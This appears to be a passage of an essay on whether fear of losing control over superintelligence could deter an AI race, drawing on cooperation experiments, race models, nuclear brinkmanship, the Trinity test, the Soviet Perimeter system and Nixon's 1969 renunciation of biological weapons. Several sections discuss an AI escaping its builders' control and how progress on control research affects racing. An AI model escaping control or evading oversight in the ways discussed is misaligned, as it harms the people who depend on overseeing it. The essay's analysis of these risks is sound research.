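Researchers can't experiment on a real race to superintelligence, but economists and biologists have paid volunteers to play games in which a group must cooperate or risk a shared loss. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave students €40 each and put them into 30 groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund. If the group's fund reached €120, its members kept what they had left. If it fell short, they all lost their remaining money with a probability announced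 in advance.

| Announced probability of loss | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 |

Each student's fair share of the target was €20. A student who paid nothing in a failing group could expect to keep €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Giving up was therefore sensible at 10% and no worse than cooperating at 50%. It is more worrying that half the groups failed at 90%, even though every member would have gained from success.

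In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), disaster was certain for any group that contributed too little, but players did not always know how much they would lose or how much they had to contribute to prevent it. The experiment put 400 students in 40 groups of ten. Players first announced a nonbinding target for the group and a nonbinding pledge of their own. Each could then contribute up to ten chips worth €0.10 and ten worth €1, and every chip contributed returned €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, a group that contributed fewer than 150 chips lost €15 per person. In other versions, a spinning wheel set the loss between €10 and €20, or the threshold between 100 and 200 chips, after the players had contributed.

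| What the players knew | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 151 chips | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 156 chips | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 77 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 80 chips | 0 of 10 |

The incentives explain the collapse. When the threshold is known to be 150 chips, a player whose nine partners have put in 135 can prevent a €15 loss by contributing the last 15, which costs €6. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who contributes it, plus the €0.05 return, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group. Uncertainty about the threshold turned the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and about four in five players contributed less than they had pledged.

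This is discouraging for AI, since nobody knows at what level of ability a system would escape control, and each company can tell itself that one more step is probably safe. Better tests might help by narrowing the range of possible thresholds. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation succeeds when that range is narrow. Groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

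Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, which suggests that the danger could deter racing even if experts disagree about whether loss of control means extinction or something milder. But the smallest possible loss in that experiment was €10, so leaders who think there may be no disaster at all are closer to the players in Milinski's 10% groups.

Several differences make the AI problem harder than these games. A generous player could make up for a stingy one, but a careful laboratory cannot cancel out a reckless one. Defectors in the games only saved a few euros, whereas the winner of an AI race might gain a large prize. The experimenters also told the players the odds, so the players had no reason to dispute them. Unlike the students, however, governments can inspect one another, punish cheating and renegotiate over years.

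*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer to a race. Its players competed in pairs and chose each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also paid more. Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising that maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to behaviour, and neither did a player's general attitude to risk. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind took more risks than those ahead. These last comparisons were not planned in advance, and the risk was not shared between players. Still, the result fits the formal models' prediction that danger restrains those who are behind less than those who are ahead.

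### When a laggard gambles

An actor that is behind in a race is not always reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a risky military technology, such as AI that analyses intelligence or controls weapons. Each state advances by chance through three levels of knowledge. In every period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it reaches the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race, but also to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

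The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 after a disaster. The "enmity" e lies between 0 and 1, so disaster is always worse than defeat. Self-deterrence ought to work best in this situation, but it can still fail.

A laggard that hates the idea of losing will gamble on deploying a system it does not fully understand if its less advanced technology has a decent chance of winning, because waiting would probably mean defeat. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a safer design, and the danger would fall. A laggard gives up if it is too far behind for a gamble to succeed or if it could live with its rival's victory. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with a new American weapon, while Russia might.

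The frontrunner may respond by taking more risk itself, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. Fear of a shared catastrophe then speeds up deployment, contrary to the self-deterrence argument.

The model implies that the danger is greatest when a moderate gap separates bitter rivals. Outsiders could reduce the risk by helping either the laggard catch up or the frontrunner pull away. Stafford and colleagues are wary of such interventions and would rather governments reduced the enmity between rivals. In their model, doing so never increases the risk.

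### When safer technology brings more risk

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a technology has become safer, as when a driver with better tyres goes faster in the rain. Stafford and colleagues show how this can happen in a race, using an example in which they set enmity at 0.3 and vary the chance that the most powerful version of the technology available to a state causes a disaster if deployed. The last column of the table follows from the other numbers in their example.

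| Danger of the most powerful version | What the two states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait, and use the weaker version only if they draw level | About 4% |
| 18% | The frontrunner uses the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use the most powerful one if they draw level | About 9% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version | About 17% |

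If engineers cut the technology's danger from 21% to 16%, a disaster would become about four times more likely, because both states would stop waiting and use the most powerful version. Each further reduction in the danger would then make a disaster less likely. But even at a danger of 5%, the lowest value in the example, the race ends in disaster about 5% of the time, slightly more often than when the technology was dangerous enough to make both states wait.

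These figures describe the safest outcome the two states could settle on, and they would change under other assumptions. Whether safety improvements raise or lower the danger depends on how hostile the states are to each other. Bitter rivals deploy their most powerful systems even when the danger is high, so they have less caution to lose when those systems become safer. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire between rivals who are only moderately hostile and still holding back.

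### Does it help to know how far the rival has got?

Mutual restraint in a stag hunt depends on each side being able to check on the other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. In their model, each state starts with some research capability and trades some performance for safety. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

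Much depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how far a small lead in performance improves the odds. If state 1 has performance k₁ and state 2 has k₂, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where m is the decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives the stronger state a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, a 73% chance if m is 10, and near certainty if m is 100.

States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, because the stronger one gives up little by being safe and the weaker one would gain little from speed, but states that learn they are close cut safety sharply to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger in most races, so it is usually safer for both states' capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own. In highly decisive races, the second effect is larger and openness adds to the danger.

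The United States pursued the Manhattan Project partly because it did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. In a race to superintelligence, knowing a rival's progress could instead intensify the race if the rivals are close and the first to finish takes everything, as many advocates of racing believe. It might then be safer for inspectors to report only whether each side is keeping to an agreed limit, rather than exactly how far each has advanced.

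### Would progress on control remove the deterrent?

If the difficulty of controlling advanced AI deters racing, making control easier should weaken the deterrent. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that if nuclear bombs went off at random, nobody would build them and there would be no nuclear threat. He compares practical alignment work to the mechanism that makes a bomb explode only when its owner wants it to.

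Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, a researcher worried about AI risk, began developing it in the mid-2010s as an alignment technique. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and ChatGPT's success helped set off the present race. *The Alignment Trap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that each advance in control attracts investment. It adds that a controllable AI is more useful to anyone who wants to dominate others, and suggests that researchers consider keeping alignment work private.

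The ChatGPT case is good evidence that alignment work can speed up AI, but weaker evidence about deterrence. Human feedback helped fix the rudeness and unreliability that had put customers off chatbots. It did not lead any company to go ahead with a superintelligence it had been holding back for fear of losing control of it.

In the simple model above, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, two states that trust each other abstain from racing only while the chance of losing control is above 10%.

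| Chance that the winner loses control | Chance of doom if the states trust each other | Chance of doom if they are already racing |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0%, because both abstain | 12% |
| 8% | 8%, because both build | 8% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |

Progress from 12% to 8% is harmful in the middle column and helpful in the last one. (The model counts only who wins and who loses, so it leaves out any benefit that a controlled superintelligence might bring to everybody.)

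One commenter on *The Alignment Trap* argued that at least one company will increase its AI's abilities about as fast as it can whatever happens, so better methods of control are almost pure gain. Better control gives little extra motive to a racer who already discounts the danger. If it thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control, perfect control would raise the expected value of winning by only a ninth. For an actor that puts its chance at 10%, the value would rise tenfold. Control research therefore mostly gives a reason to race to actors who now abstain out of fear, and it protects people from the actors already racing.

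At present the last column seems to describe the leading companies better. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Gan, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. If fear of losing control came to support a real pause, modest progress on control could end the pause too soon.

Whether leaders are deterred depends more on what they believe about control than on what is true. If leaders on both sides wrongly thought the chance of losing control had fallen from 12% to 8%, both would build and face the full 12%. A technique that makes today's systems behave well without making stronger ones controllable could cause this mistake. Research that exposes failures of control can make an overconfident builder more cautious.

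Stafford and colleagues advise researchers that it is sometimes better to delay sharing safety results until the work has gone far enough to reduce the risk substantially. That makes sense while rivals are holding back, but once they are racing, keeping a working safety method secret would mainly withhold it from the most reckless of them, when it might have prevented a disaster.

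## Can a weapon that its owner cannot control still be worth having?

The argument against racing assumes that a superintelligence gives its builder power only if the builder can control it. Cold War strategists studied a similar question about nuclear weapons and found that a weapon that might destroy its owner can still frighten an enemy into giving way, sometimes precisely because the owner cannot fully control it.

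### A machine nobody would buy

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, imagined the extreme case. For $10 billion, the United States could bury a device able to kill everyone on Earth and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the country. If five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the device and nobody could stop it. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*.

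Kahn thought a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents, and controllable, according to *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of his work (Wohlstetter, 2010). The Doomsday Machine is as frightening as a weapon can be, and an attacker could not hope that the president would lose his nerve. It would have cost only about a fifth of what the United States spent on defence in 1960. Kahn thought that, coding errors aside, it would seem the ideal deterrent against a direct attack.

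He rejected the machine because it was "not sufficiently controllable". Deterrence can fail, and if it did, the machine would kill too many people without giving anyone a chance to reconsider. He would also have objected to replacing the computer with a switch in the leaders' hands. He doubted that the United States or its allies would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. He believed most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or give in to the enemy's demands to the point of surrender. He had once worried that a colonel would hear about the idea and order a study of it, but everyone he spoke to found the machine unacceptable.

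Kahn also noticed that leaders were less troubled by what he called a Homicide Pact, in which each side's weapons would destroy the other. The result might be nearly as bad, but "practical men" preferred being killed by the enemy to being killed by their own equipment. If he was right, leaders should find an AI that attacks its builder more repellent than an equally deadly war.

But he was confident that nobody would build the machine partly because both superpowers had too much to lose. He expected that other countries would one day be rich enough to build advanced weapons and still be desperate or ambitious enough "to gamble all".

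### A threat that leaves something to chance

Threatening to destroy oneself along with an enemy is hard to do convincingly, because the enemy can guess that the threatener will back out. The economist Thomas Schelling offered a solution in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If one person in a rowing boat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe it. If the first person instead starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row.

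Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. He compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper, on which a person might slip and drag down the adversary roped to him. His purest example is a black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins every day, and on certain numbers the box starts a total war. Its owner shows the Russians that it will keep running until they meet his demands and that he cannot switch it off. He never has to decide to start a war, so the Russians gain nothing by doubting his resolve.

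The risk can be small. Suppose that a rival gains 1 by defying a demand, loses X in a disaster, and gets 0 by conceding. If defiance brings a disaster with probability r, the rival does better to concede when

(1 − r) − rX < 0, or r > 1/(1 + X).

If disaster is 99 times as bad as getting away with defiance is good, any risk above 1% is enough.

Keeping the risk small also limits the threatener's expected loss if it misjudges its rival. Suppose the threatener gains 1 if the rival concedes and loses 99 in a disaster, and there is a 10% chance that the rival will never concede. Threatening certain disaster if the rival refuses has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 × 99, or −9, which is worse than making no threat. Threatening a 2% risk of disaster has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.02 × 99, or about 0.7.

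### Raising the risk until one side yields

In a crisis, both sides can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two states are in a dispute where winning is worth 10 to State 1 and 4 to State 2. For either state, conceding is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −100. The risk of disaster is 1% in the first round and rises by one percentage point each round, and either state can concede before any round. If each state always hopes that one more round will make the other concede, it stays in while the risk for that round is below V/(V + 100), where V is the value it puts on winning. This threshold, which is the same kind as in the race models, is 9.1% for State 1 and 3.8% for State 2.

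| Round | Risk in the round | State 1 | State 2 | Chance of disaster so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Stays | Stays | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | Stays | Stays | 3% |
| 3 | 3% | Stays | Stays | 6% |
| 4 | 4% | Stays | Concedes | 6% |

State 1 wins, but only after both states have run a 6% risk of disaster. If State 2 had known how far its rival would go, it would have conceded at the start and neither would have run any risk. If both states valued winning at 10, neither would concede until after the ninth round, when the chance of disaster would have reached 37%.

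The side that fears disaster less has an advantage, even if it is mistaken. If State 2 believed that it would lose only 30 in a disaster, its limit would rise to nearly 12% and it would outlast State 1. The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that such differences between leaders, including differences in self-control and resilience, turn chance into leverage. In an AI race, a government that underestimated the danger could therefore extract concessions from one that judged it correctly.

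Strategists still use Schelling's idea. An August 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, applied it to the defence of Taiwan. But a roundtable published by the international security forum RJISSF points out that the idea depends on a strong possibility that leaders will stumble into a war they do not want. If leaders can nearly always stop in time, deliberately raising the risk of war is mostly a bluff. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has disputed the common view that leaders stumbled into the First World War.

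### Could an AI project make such a threat?

Hunter Ash's objection that building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act also applies to using one as a threat. Schelling imagined a driver who speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw away his gun. The threat works because going faster gradually makes a crash more likely. If the car were perfectly safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to crash at 60, the driver would never dare reach 60, and the hitchhiker would know it. A superintelligence certain to escape as soon as it existed would be useless as a threat for the same reason.

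The danger might instead grow gradually, with each larger training run or each new task a company gives its AI agents. A government could then announce that it would keep going until its rival accepted a treaty or dropped a territorial claim. Schelling thought that creating a shared risk would appeal most to the side losing a limited war, which suggests that a country behind in the AI race would have more use for this tactic than the leader.

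The tactic would work only if the rival believed in the danger. A rival that thought superintelligence was controllable would see the tactic as an ordinary attempt to win the race and would speed up its own project. A rival that did believe in the danger might sabotage the project rather than make concessions, and MAIM would turn that response into a standing threat.

Conceding must also end the danger. Schelling's box stops when the Russians comply, but an agreement between two governments would not stop an AI that had already escaped. Even if the project halted in time, its discoveries and perhaps copies of its models would remain. But if a government could halt the project whenever it liked, its rival could wait for it to back down.

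If two governments tried this tactic at once, they would look much like two governments racing. Kahn foresaw a similar problem with a Doomsday Machine programmed to punish a list of forbidden Soviet acts. The Soviet Union would rush to build its own, and the first rule on each side's list would probably forbid the other side's machine.

A state could also try to keep a dangerous AI isolated and threaten to release it if attacked. It could then build the AI without using it, but it would have to contain the AI for years, so a state that could not control the AI at all could not make this threat.

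### The calculation before Trinity

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, is a rare case in which builders feared that a single test might destroy the world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that heat from the fusion could spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became the project's scientific director, took a train to consult Arthur Compton, the head of its Chicago laboratory, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely.

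The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy as radiation. Teller and two colleagues published a classified analysis of this in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first test. They deliberately exaggerated how easily nitrogen would fuse and still found that the losses always exceeded the gains. At one temperature, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, according to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023). That temperature was far above anything the bombs then under consideration could produce.

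It is less clear how worried the physicists still were in July 1945. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that he had been completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe, tired of the subject by then, played down the lingering concern. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists could not call ignition impossible. Experiments at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed that fusion was even less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

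Compton seems to have had an explicit limit. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to gamble with the end of mankind. In the simple race model, someone who stops at three in a million thinks doom is about 333,000 times as bad as winning is good. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

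Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no calculation behind Compton's number. The 1946 report gives no probability, and Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Kent still thinks Compton probably gave the number, because Compton never corrected Buck. If Compton did give it, the number is good evidence of what he thought he could justify in public, but weaker evidence of what he would have done in 1945 if the calculated risk had been one in a thousand.

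Germany is not a clearer case of self-deterrence. It had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, but largely for logistical reasons, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, did recall that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" to hear that a chain reaction might turn the Earth into a glowing star.

The physicists went ahead because well-understood laws of physics and a worst case they could calculate had convinced them that the danger was not real. AI researchers have no comparable way to show that a superintelligence would stay under control, so a laboratory that applied Compton's limit would have to stop.

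### Perimeter and the fear of firing too early

The Soviet Union came closest to building a real Doomsday Machine. Its leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation, so engineers developed a backup system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence watched a test of it without recognising what it was. A command missile flew from a site in southern Russia and relayed a launch order to a second missile in Kazakhstan, which launched automatically, as Blair (1993) describes in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*.

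*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the procedure. If the leaders suspected an attack, they could send a preliminary command, which authorised a reserve command post to act but did not launch anything. Before issuing a launch order, the post had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that it had lost both the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff. Perimeter's command missiles could then broadcast the order directly to the silos.

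Blair described the system as automatic once activated, except for a small team carrying out mechanical procedures. Podvig finds this doubtful. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode that they would switch on in a crisis, warning the United States that they had done so. This was close to Schelling's black box, but the idea lacked the leadership's support and the system never ran that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, although outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

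A government willing to spend heavily on nuclear weapons thus chose not to give the final decision to a machine, even one that would act only after an attack. Wired's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) reports that the United States had also built command missiles and sensors to detect nuclear explosions, but never joined them into an automatic system because it feared accidents. American presidents did give up some control, however. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, Blair reports, they authorized military commanders in advance to retaliate if the commanders lost contact with Washington and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

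Perimeter reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch on a warning that might be false, a benefit Kahn had not considered. Leaders who think an attack may destroy their ability to respond are under pressure to fire at the first warning, but they can wait if they know that retaliation is guaranteed. According to a Wired passage included in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Valery Yarynich, who had worked on the system, and Alexander Zheleznyakov said the Soviet Union had built it to deter its own hotheads from launching too soon. The leaders gained more control over whether to launch on a warning by giving up some control over retaliation that they expected to happen after their deaths.

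Perimeter could provide this benefit in secret, but it could deter the United States only if the United States knew about it. Yarynich later called keeping it secret "utter stupidity", according to West Hawaii Today (2012). The system also created a new risk of inadvertent nuclear war. RAND analysts count a false indication of attack from Perimeter among three main routes to such a war.

Perimeter is still a poor analogy for an escaped superintelligence, because it could act only after the leaders had activated it and could not gain powers that its designers had not given it.

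### Did nuclear winter deter anyone?

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues reported in *Science* that smoke from burning cities could block out most sunlight for weeks or months. They calculated that temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25 °C after a war of several thousand megatons. Even 100 megatons might cause serious cooling if the bombs fell on cities.

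Sagan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a large first strike could ruin the attacker even if the victim never fired back. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe at very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads and urged both superpowers to cut their arsenals below it. If governments had accepted this argument from self-deterrence, their war plans and arsenals should have changed.

The idea of nuclear winter certainly affected what American and Soviet leaders said. President Ronald Reagan mentioned it in a 1985 interview when explaining why nobody could win a nuclear war, and compared it with the "year without a summer" after a volcanic eruption in 1815. The Soviet government publicised its own scientists' climate models. In 2000 Mikhail Gorbachev said the models had been a great stimulus for him to act.

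The effect of nuclear winter on policy is much harder to find. In March 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for its existing policies, including research on missile defence. The United States and the Soviet Union began eliminating some of their missiles under a 1987 treaty, but Gorbachev also had a failing economy and the Chernobyl disaster to think about, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before 1983. The START treaty of 1991 still allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules, three times the top of Sagan's range.

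Scientific doubt made the finding easier to set aside. In 1986 Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson used a better model of the atmosphere and found milder cooling, which became known as "nuclear autumn". Later climate models revived the fear of global famine, and in 2012 Alan Robock and Owen Toon called the danger "self-assured destruction".

But better science might not have changed much, because both governments already believed that a nuclear war would be catastrophic. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* shows that the Soviet leadership recognised this but still supported preparations to fight a war that nobody could survive. Nuclear winter gave leaders another reason not to fire their weapons, but not a strong reason to give them up. A larger disaster could even make the threat of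 stumbling into war more effective, because in Schelling's formula a smaller risk is then enough.

### When a lack of control attracts an owner

| | When the owner is in danger | Who can stop it | Does the rival know about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn's Doomsday Machine | As soon as it is running, because of errors | Nobody, once triggered | Yes, or it would not deter |
| Schelling's black box | As soon as it is running | The rival, by conceding | Yes |
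| Perimeter | Mainly in a crisis, after activation | Leaders, until they lose contact | No, during the Cold War |
| Nuclear arsenals that could cause nuclear winter | Mainly in war | Leaders, until they fire | Yes |
| A superintelligence nobody can control | During or soon after building | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps only when it is too late |

Whether such a weapon is worth having depends most on when it endangers its owner. If the danger comes mainly from using it, the owner can keep it for decades as a threat, and fear of its effects is a reason not to use it rather than a reason to give it up. The same could be true of biological weapons, which a state can store even if it could not control an epidemic. If merely having the weapon is dangerous, as with Kahn's machine, the owner is at risk every day and needs a large and quick reward to justify keeping it.

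An ongoing danger can provide such a reward if the rival can see it and can end it by conceding. The rival won't be frightened by a danger it doesn't know about, and it has no reason to concede if doing so won't stop the danger. A finished superintelligence that nobody can control would not provide this reward, even if everyone knew about it, because conceding would not stop it.

Governments would have to decide much earlier, however, while the project is still unfinished. At that stage, leaders may think that the serious danger still lies ahead, that they can stop before reaching it, and that their rival can see enough progress to worry. So even a government that agrees the finished system would be worthless can find the unfinished project worth having as a threat or a bargaining chip. The danger is that nobody knows how much further the project can go before it becomes impossible to stop.

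## Did fear of uncontrollable effects stop states from building biological weapons?

When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, President Richard Nixon said it was because their effects might be impossible to control. If that was his real reason, the decision is the best historical example of a government abandoning a weapon out of self-deterrence. Secret papers from that year show that his advisers doubted they could control the weapons, but also that hardly anyone in the government thought the weapons worth keeping. The Soviet Union had the same reason to fear these diseases, yet it expanded its programme after promising to end it.

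### A review that began with bad publicity

The United States started its biological weapons programme during the Second World War, and by the late 1960s it had several germs and toxins ready for use. In April 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for the first review of the policy in more than 15 years because he expected public criticism to grow (Wampler 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). The government already faced protests over its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and a nerve gas test in Utah had killed about 3,000 sheep in 1968.

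Nixon announced the result on 25 November in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969). He said that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. He had "therefore" decided that the United States would renounce every form of biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing from the Soviet Union in return, but said that American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes and that restraint would not leave the United States open to surprise.

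He treated chemical weapons differently. The United States promised not to use them first, but it kept them.

### What officials thought about control

Officials doubted in private, as well as in public, that biological weapons could be controlled. In a top-secret summary for a meeting on 30 October, the staff of President Nixon's National Security Council described biological agents as "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could be confident of confining the effects even to a large target area. *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, which the staff also wrote and the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published, described the weapons' effectiveness and controllability as "admittedly questionable".

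*NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), the National Security Council's minutes, records that Kissinger asked whether an epidemic in Western Europe could be kept from spreading to Eastern Europe. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the population could be prepared. None of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person, but Vannoy did not say so. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, later said that a temporarily disabling chemical agent would be more useful than a biological one, partly because it was not contagious. Some senior officials therefore seem to have worried about epidemics that their own weapons could not have caused.

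Nixon met his full National Security Council on 18 November. He began by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant, and one "about which we have little real knowledge". Lee DuBridge, his science adviser, told him that they did not know how a biological attack would spread and were unsure about possible epidemics. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the minutes of the meeting and part of the report government departments had prepared for it. The report listed uncertain control as an argument against keeping lethal biological weapons, but a footnote added that tests suggested control was possible in anything short of a strategic attack.

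The difficulty of controlling biological weapons was only one of several objections to them. Diseases take time to make people ill, so the weapons would be a slow way to retaliate. DuBridge thought two weeks might pass before an attack took effect, and another two before a counterattack did. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably have made biological ones redundant. The council's staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

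Most of Nixon's advisers agreed that the United States should give up biological weapons. That summer, the President's Science Advisory Committee had recommended renouncing the weapons and destroying the stocks, and DuBridge endorsed this in October. Laird told the council that biological weapons did not deter anyone and that the country should renounce them. State Department staff urged William Rogers, the secretary of state, to support Laird.

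Only the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the stockpile and the ability to make more. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, argued that nobody could verify what the Soviet Union had, and that being unable to respond to an attack would be a catastrophe. He also argued that the programme was cheap, with agents and delivery systems costing $7 million a year, and said the stocks were measured in pounds rather than tons. But later in the meeting he conceded that the military felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and he supported a minimal defensive research programme.

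### Meselson and the danger of a cheap weapon

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been making a different argument for years, that biological weapons were against American interests because they were cheap. In the summer of 1963, while working for the government's arms control agency, he visited the main biological weapons laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where an officer told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. As Meselson recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he soon realised that a cheap weapon of mass destruction was the last thing the United States should want. The country had an advantage because almost nobody else could afford nuclear weapons, and its own research was showing poorer countries a cheaper alternative.

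Meselson knew Kissinger from Harvard. When Kissinger joined the new Nixon administration, Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space. Kissinger later told Meselson that he had passed the book to Nixon and that it had made a big impression.

Other scientists supported him. Meselson co-chaired a meeting of 29 scientists, lawyers and disarmament experts in July 1969, and Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, sent Kissinger a report on it. The group thought biological weapons were too uncertain to be much use and added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. It was more willing to accept a limited stock of chemical weapons in Europe, because the Soviet Union had them too.

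Meselson's argument depends on the weapons working. In an interview for PBS's *Plague War*, he called the idea that Americans had thought them ineffective "a myth", though a good one, because people who believe it have less reason to build such weapons. Nixon's statement was about the weapons' uncontrollable effects, while Meselson worried about losing control of who had them. A government can be confident that its weapon will work as planned and still decide that the world would be safer if nobody developed it.

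Meselson's influence is hard to measure, because much of the story comes from what he recalled decades later. A record of a telephone call on the day of the announcement supports part of his account. Meselson asked whether his paper had been useful, and Kissinger said it had, because it showed people inside and outside the government working together. Kissinger also said doing the work quietly had made it hard for opponents to organise. He evidently valued Meselson for political reasons as well as scientific ones.

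### Was the stated reason false?

Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological and chemical weapons, called Nixon's public explanation "demonstrably false" in *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology (2000). He wrote that extensive field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions, and that they could not have started a global plague because none of them was contagious. Tucker found it plausible that Nixon was trying to mislead other countries into thinking that biological weapons had little military value.

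Tucker is right that the existing arsenal could not have caused a global epidemic. But Nixon renounced all biological weapons, including contagious ones that the United States might have developed later, and his statement that such weapons "may" produce epidemics was true of the class as a whole.

The trials are harder to judge. In 2010 the journalist David Hoffman read several thousand pages of reports on them, and the reports suggested that the weapons could have caused heavy casualties over wide areas. In an exchange of emails, *nixon decision of 1969* (Hoffman, 2010), he asked Meselson why the results differed so much from what Nixon had said. Meselson had heard, at second hand, that a general in the army's Chemical Corps considered the reports inaccurate and the trials not very satisfactory. Hoffman also found a memo showing errors in 12 of the 30 tables the programme used to estimate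 casualties, with some figures wrong by a factor of ten. The trials used animals, so how people would respond was also uncertain.

Nixon's scientists could have known about the results. Richard Garwin, who served on the President's Science Advisory Committee, told Hoffman that the committee had reviewed all of them. So the army's secrecy alone cannot explain DuBridge's warning about unknown spread. He may have thought that trials in a few places could not show what would happen in a war, or he may not have studied the results closely.

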